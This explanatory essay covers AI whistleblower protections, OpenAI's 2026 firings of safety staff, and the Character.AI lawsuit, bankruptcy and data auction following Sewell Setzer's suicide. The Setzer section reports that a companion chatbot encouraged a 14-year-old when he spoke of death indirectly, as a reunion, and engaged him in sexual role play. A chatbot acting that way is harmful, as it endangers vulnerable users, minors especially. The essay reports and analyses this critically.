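OpenAI's spokeswoman told Roose that the company already had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline would satisfy the second principle only if reports also reached the board, regulators and an independent expert. Saunders's example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later asked Altman how employees were using the company's new AI safety hotline and how the company followed up on their reports, according to CapEdge. The two employees who warned executives before the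 2026 breach had no difficulty reaching them, and even a good hotline may not help when management has heard the warning and disagrees.

Lawrence Lessig, a prominent legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group pro bono. He told Roose that employees are an important line of defence for safety, and that this defence will disappear if they face retribution for speaking freely. He also said, correctly, that traditional whistleblower protections typically apply to reports of illegal activity.

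### What the law protects

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal protection for private-sector workers generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further, but it protects warnings about danger only when the risk is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues define as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It separately protects reports that a developer has broken the act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards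 that critics had wanted. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something wrong may have no protection under it.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would set a lower threshold. It would protect employees who report a violation of law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The phrase comes from the law protecting federal government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe.

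Under the bill, as Luskin explains, employees could take concerns to Congress, the attorney general, most federal regulators or their own supervisor. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* names 22 groups that backed the bill. But in June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

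That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but Luskin says the original bill already covered them.

The defence bill then met opposition unrelated to whistleblowers. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reported that the House passed its own version a week later, by 216 votes to 212. In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on technology cooperation with Israel, according to Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure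 from defense bill* (2026). The whistleblower amendment had not become law.

Suppose SB 53 and both federal proposals had been in force in 2022, and an OpenAI employee had told a federal agency that Microsoft had tested Bing in India without the joint safety board's approval. Ordinary whistleblower law would probably not have protected the employee, because skipping a private review is not in itself illegal. SB 53 would probably not have helped either, because strange answers from a search engine in a small trial were very unlikely to injure more than 50 people. The employee could have argued that OpenAI had broken its published safety framework, but only if the framework had included the joint review, and even then Microsoft was the company that skipped it.

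The federal bill and the amendment, whose protections are nearly the same, both come closer. The missing approval was certainly specific, but the danger would be hard to call substantial. The employee's best argument would be that the board failed to act after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely, and even that argument would need some reason to think the public was at risk.

Luskin proposes extending the bill to employees who report that their employer has failed to follow its own safety protocols. That would clearly cover a Microsoft employee who reported the test. The proposal is attractive because early, fairly minor lapses such as a skipped review are worth hearing about before anything worse happens. But a company that faced legal trouble for breaking its own safety rules might write fewer of them, unless the law also required it to have some.

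The open letter's third principle would have covered the Bing report. An untested model could cause harm, and disclosing that Bing was using it would not have helped a rival copy it. The principle would also have let the employee go to a newspaper. SB 53 and the federal bill do not protect disclosures to the press, so they would not have protected Kokotajlo for talking to Roose.

### The 2026 dismissals

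In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. According to Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a campaign group's statement based on a Wall Street Journal report, she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her warnings. She denied the accusation.

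The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Someone can be right about a product and still mistreat a colleague, and a company can act on a genuine complaint more eagerly because the person is inconvenient. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that almost no one could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this would itself send a message to the remaining staff. Outsiders can't rule out OpenAI's explanation either. The federal bill would at least have let her file a complaint with the Labor Department and given her a route to federal court, where she could have challenged the company's account. Her warning about child exploitation seems to describe a substantial and specific danger, and she would not have needed to show that 50 people might be hurt.

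Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

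OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Citing a letter by House Democrats, Constantin wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. A company recovering from a serious breach has good reason to control who hears the details, and it cannot check messages that have disappeared.

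The researchers had given their side the day before OpenAI's statement, in a letter to its safety oversight bodies that they also posted online. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had coordinated with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email to an executive, whose inbox she could still access because the IT department had not removed her old permissions, and had reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about less monitorable AI designs to The Information,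 a technology news site.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for whistleblowers, called the dismissals hypocritical. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commentary also relayed Balesni's claim that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If he is right, OpenAI objected to his contact with these organizations as well as to how he handled information.

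The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI said they were, while the researchers said the relevant policies were still changing. OpenAI could do much to resolve this by publishing the policies that applied at the time and describing, in general terms, what each person did wrong. The disappearing messages make a full answer harder, because they might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the company's account.

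House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers described their contacts as part of their jobs. The federal bill would probably not have protected their chats with Greenblatt, since he was not a government official, a member of Congress or their supervisor. The 2024 letter's principles come closer to covering the chats because they let employees take concerns to an independent organisation, but the researchers would still have had to be raising a risk-related concern rather than just doing their normal work. The researchers made a simpler request, that OpenAI clearly state how employees may work with outside safety groups. This would take the company little effort and would also make it easier to discipline someone who really had broken the rules.

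In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Their 11 sets of questions covered what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. The deadline was 13 November, and no reply from OpenAI had become public by early December. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the letter, had already complained in September that the company's answer to his previous letter fell short (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He and his co-signatories were in the House minority and could not compel a better answer.

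## The death of Sewell Setzer and the chatbot maker's responsibility

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his 14th birthday, and died in February 2024. He talked mostly to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones, which he called Dany. Roose (2024) based his account, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, on an interview with Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, a draft of her legal complaint, other court filings, and parts of Setzer's journal and chat logs. Roose also questioned the company and tested the app.

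Most of this evidence reached Roose through one side of a lawsuit. Garcia, who is a lawyer, spoke to him during a press tour timed to its filing, as he told his readers. That Friday he played part of an interview with her on Hard Fork, according to Fortune. The logs and the journal are stronger evidence than her recollections, because Setzer wrote his part of them before the lawsuit. Character.AI also checked Setzer's account. The only correction Roose reported was that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the chatbot's more sexual replies, using a feature that lets users replace its words with their own. Most of the replies were unedited.

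Setzer updated the chatbot Dany on his life dozens of times a day. His grades fell, he got into trouble at school, and he lost interest in Formula 1 and in playing Fortnite with his friends. His parents saw him withdrawing but did not know about the chatbot. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, but his mother said he had never had serious mental health problems before. A therapist saw him five times and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

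Roose included facts that complicate the story. He wrote that Setzer knew Dany was not a real person, and that a message above every chat reminded him that the characters' words were made up. When Setzer told the chatbot that he sometimes thought about suicide, it stayed in character and told him not to talk like that. Roose also cautioned that adolescent mental health problems "rarely stem from a single cause".

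Roose tested the app by recreating many of the kinds of conversation Setzer had, including talk of depression and self-harm, and no warning appeared. Character.AI had recently begun showing some users a pop-up that directed them to a suicide prevention hotline if they typed certain words (in the United States, people can call or text 988). The pop-ups were not active when Setzer died, so the test adds little to what is known about his chats, but it shows that they still did not appear reliably eight months after his death.

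### Whether the chatbot contributed

The word "blamed" in Roose's headline combines the questions of whether the chatbot contributed to the death, whether the product was defective, and whether the company is legally liable. These questions can have different answers. A car with faulty brakes may crash because the driver fell asleep, and the law may protect a publisher even when its book led a reader towards harm.

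A year after Roose's column, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) reported a much fuller set of the chats in The New York Times Magazine. They showed that the chatbot's response depended heavily on Setzer's wording. If he used words like "suicide", Dany tried to dissuade him, and a separate therapist character urged him to talk to his family or call a hotline. But when he spoke of death indirectly, as a reunion with Dany, it encouraged him. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a plain statement about suicide and a romantic fantasy lead to different replies. The exchange in Roose's column is much less reassuring than it looks, because it shows only how the chatbot handled the easier case, an explicit mention of suicide.

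Setzer may also have understood less about what he was talking to than Roose suggested. Garcia alleged in court that he lacked the maturity to understand that Dany was not real. In journal entries that Barron quotes, Setzer wrote about the character as someone who loved him. A 14-year-old can correctly say that a chatbot is not a person and still organise his life around it.

The chatbot probably contributed to Setzer's death, because it had become the centre of his emotional life and his thoughts about dying had become tied to it. It is much harder to know how much it contributed. He may already have been becoming ill when he withdrew from his friends and turned to the chatbot for comfort, in which case some of the apparent damage began before he used it. Garcia came to think that taking away his phone a few days before he died had left him grieving for a companion. Her explanation still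 involves his attachment to the chatbot, but puts less weight on what the chatbot wrote.

Research on other users can't settle this. The largest relevant experiment, by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed to help a little with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

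The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but the participants decided how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, and lonely people may have chatted more. The participants were also adults using a general-purpose assistant for a month, while Setzer was a child who spent ten months in romantic role play.

Trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose, for illustration, that a companion app drove one user in 10,000 into a severe crisis. A trial of 981 people would have only about a 9 percent chance of including even one such person, yet there would be 2,000 of them among Character.AI's 20 million users. An average result, whether reassuring or worrying, would not show whether the app harmed Setzer.

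### Whether the product was defective

Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida. Barron called it the first federal case in which anyone had accused an AI company of causing a user's death. Garcia's central claims rested on product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for injuries caused by a defect in its product or a failure to warn of the product's dangers.

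Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), issued that May. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the start, so her ruling is not evidence of what Character.AI or Google did.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that product liability didn't apply. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Parents have sued over an Ozzy Osbourne song, Dungeons & Dragons and the video game Mortal Kombat after a child's death, and Barron noted that they lost each case. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

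Garcia alleged design defects that included no age check, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering and "uhm". Conway's distinction works well for the first two, because an age check and a stricter version for minors could have kept a 14-year-old out of sexual role play, whatever the characters wrote to adults. It fits the mannerisms poorly, since a chatbot's human manner consists almost entirely of its words.

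The failure-to-warn claim also survived, though it looks weaker to an outsider. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, but she had never heard of Character.AI while he was alive, so a warning inside the app would not have reached her. Her better argument is that the app stores rated it suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024, and a stricter rating might have kept it off his phone. The message that everything was made up was also a weak warning, because it did not mention the risk of becoming dependent on the characters.

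Garcia also had to show that the company owed her son a duty of care. Conway rejected the idea that controlling the app was like having custody of Setzer, as a hospital has of a patient. She accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

Barron's reporting gives some support to the claim that the harm was foreseeable. Shazeer and De Freitas had led work on an earlier Google chatbot, Meena, which Google held back over safety concerns. Former employees told him anonymously that suicide had been a major worry. The engineers could get good answers when a user mentioned suicide outright, but depressed people often speak indirectly, and the model responded poorly when they did. Romal Thoppilan, who ran safety for the project, wrote a memo on such cases and then left with the founders to start Character.AI.

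Garcia told Roose that the company had behaved recklessly. The Meena history is the best public evidence for her claim, because the weakness those engineers discussed also appears in Setzer's chats. It does not prove recklessness, since Meena was an earlier model and the published accounts do not show what safety work the founders did on the new one. Still, the problem is very unlikely to have surprised them.

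### Whether the company was liable

Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, has protected social media companies from many lawsuits. It covers only information that comes from somebody else. Roose explained that it might therefore not protect Character.AI, whose own model generated the chatbot's messages.

A user had created the Daenerys character and Setzer had apparently edited some replies, so the company could plausibly claim Section 230 protection for the character's description and those edits. It would have more trouble claiming protection for the rest, since Garcia alleged that characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, so the case did not test the argument.

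The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. Character.AI's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin, argued that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes even if the chatbot itself has no rights, just as readers have a right to the works of a dead author who no longer has any. Garcia's lawyers replied that text with no human idea behind it isn't speech.

Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games, which the Supreme Court protected because they communicate ideas, but had not explained what the two had in common. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves moderation to an AI model has made any expressive choice of its own.

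FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech group, called this analysis "cursory" and noted that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made a more substantial argument for the company, telling Barron that if chatbot output is not speech, Congress could forbid AI models to criticise the government. Shannon Vallor, an AI ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, thought the company's case "absurd" because a character's text expresses only probabilities and not anyone's thoughts.

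Volokh's worry is serious, and making one company pay damages would not justify giving the government control over what AI models may write. But Garcia's claim about age checks could have survived even if Blavin had convinced the court that the chatbot's output was speech, because a rule that companies must check ages before offering sexual role play censors no opinion. Her complaints about what Dany wrote would have been much more likely to fail.

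Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let two theories against it proceed. The first was that Google had supplied a component, as Garcia alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google. The second was that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a defective product by providing specialised computing services after its own employees had studied the dangers of such models. Conway also let Garcia pursue the allegation that Google had received her son's data, while acknowledging that evidence might disprove it. Google's spokesman had told Roose that its licence gave it no access to user data.

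Conway permanently dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the conduct did not meet Florida's standard of outrageousness, which typically requires offensive physical contact, and was directed at Setzer, not his mother. She also dismissed Alphabet from the case at Garcia's request. The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. Conway did not decide that question and allowed them to raise it again after 90 days. The question mattered financially because Google had paid $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal that brought the founders back, and Barron put Shazeer's share at about $750 million.

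### The objections to the campaign

Roose wrote that critics saw lawsuits like this one as a moral panic based on shaky evidence, a cash grab by lawyers, or a simplistic attempt to blame technology for all of teenagers' mental health problems. He himself used the phrase "doom-industrial complex" for the groups competing to hold technology companies to account for harm to children. Garcia's lead lawyer, Matthew Bergman, had worked on asbestos cases before founding a firm that sued Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and Roblox. He brought in a second group, the Tech Justice Law Project. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, served as technical adviser.

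Bergman told Roose that releasing Character.AI was like "releasing asbestos fibers in the streets". The comparison helps his critics more than him, because decades of research established that asbestos kills, while Roose had found the claims about AI companions' effects on mental health, good and bad, largely unproven. Anyone who uses Setzer's death to show what companions do to teenagers in general can fairly be accused of moral panic, and Roose warned that Setzer's story might not be typical.

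The lack of extensive research is a much weaker defense against the narrower complaint that an app open to 13-year-olds had no parental controls and no safety features for minors. Roose reported both gaps, which the company could have seen without a large body of research. Shortly after he asked for comment, the company said it would add a notice after an hour's use, a clearer disclaimer and more words that trigger the hotline pop-up for minors.

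The lawyers' financial interest can't change what the chat logs contain, but it can affect which cases they bring and how they describe them. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called Conway's ruling "truly historic", a generous description of a decision that let a case continue. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers might end up destroying the AI industry.

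Garcia answered the critics in more personal terms, telling Roose that it all felt like "a big experiment" in which her son was "just collateral damage". In September 2025, she objected before the Senate to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

Roose distinguished this campaign from the AI safety movement, which he described as more concerned with preventing powerful systems from misbehaving. The distinction is sound, because Bergman came to AI from work on asbestos and social media, and none of Garcia's claims depend on AI becoming more capable than it was in 2023.

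### Settlement, bankruptcy and auction

Conway had set a trial for November 2026, but in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several brought by other families, on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and no court has decided whether the app was defective or whether its output is speech. Garcia had asked for changes to the product as well as damages. Character.AI had already made the largest change in 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called "extraordinary", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Early in 2026 it announced further measures to direct users to help if they mention suicide or self-harm.

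Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) listed high costs first, followed by possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, which suggests that Garcia's lawsuit alone did not cause the bankruptcy.

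The bankruptcy raised a new question about responsibility because users' private conversations were among the company's most valuable assets. Within two days of the filing, state attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling the data. The draft sale contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

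On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the app and its data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The opening bid was $10 million and placed no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reported more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered by minors.

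Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The company said it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This concession meets the attorneys general's most urgent objection, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, and the lack of age checks was one of the defects Garcia had alleged. The company also did not make clear what would happen to chats that users wrote as children if those users have since turned 18.
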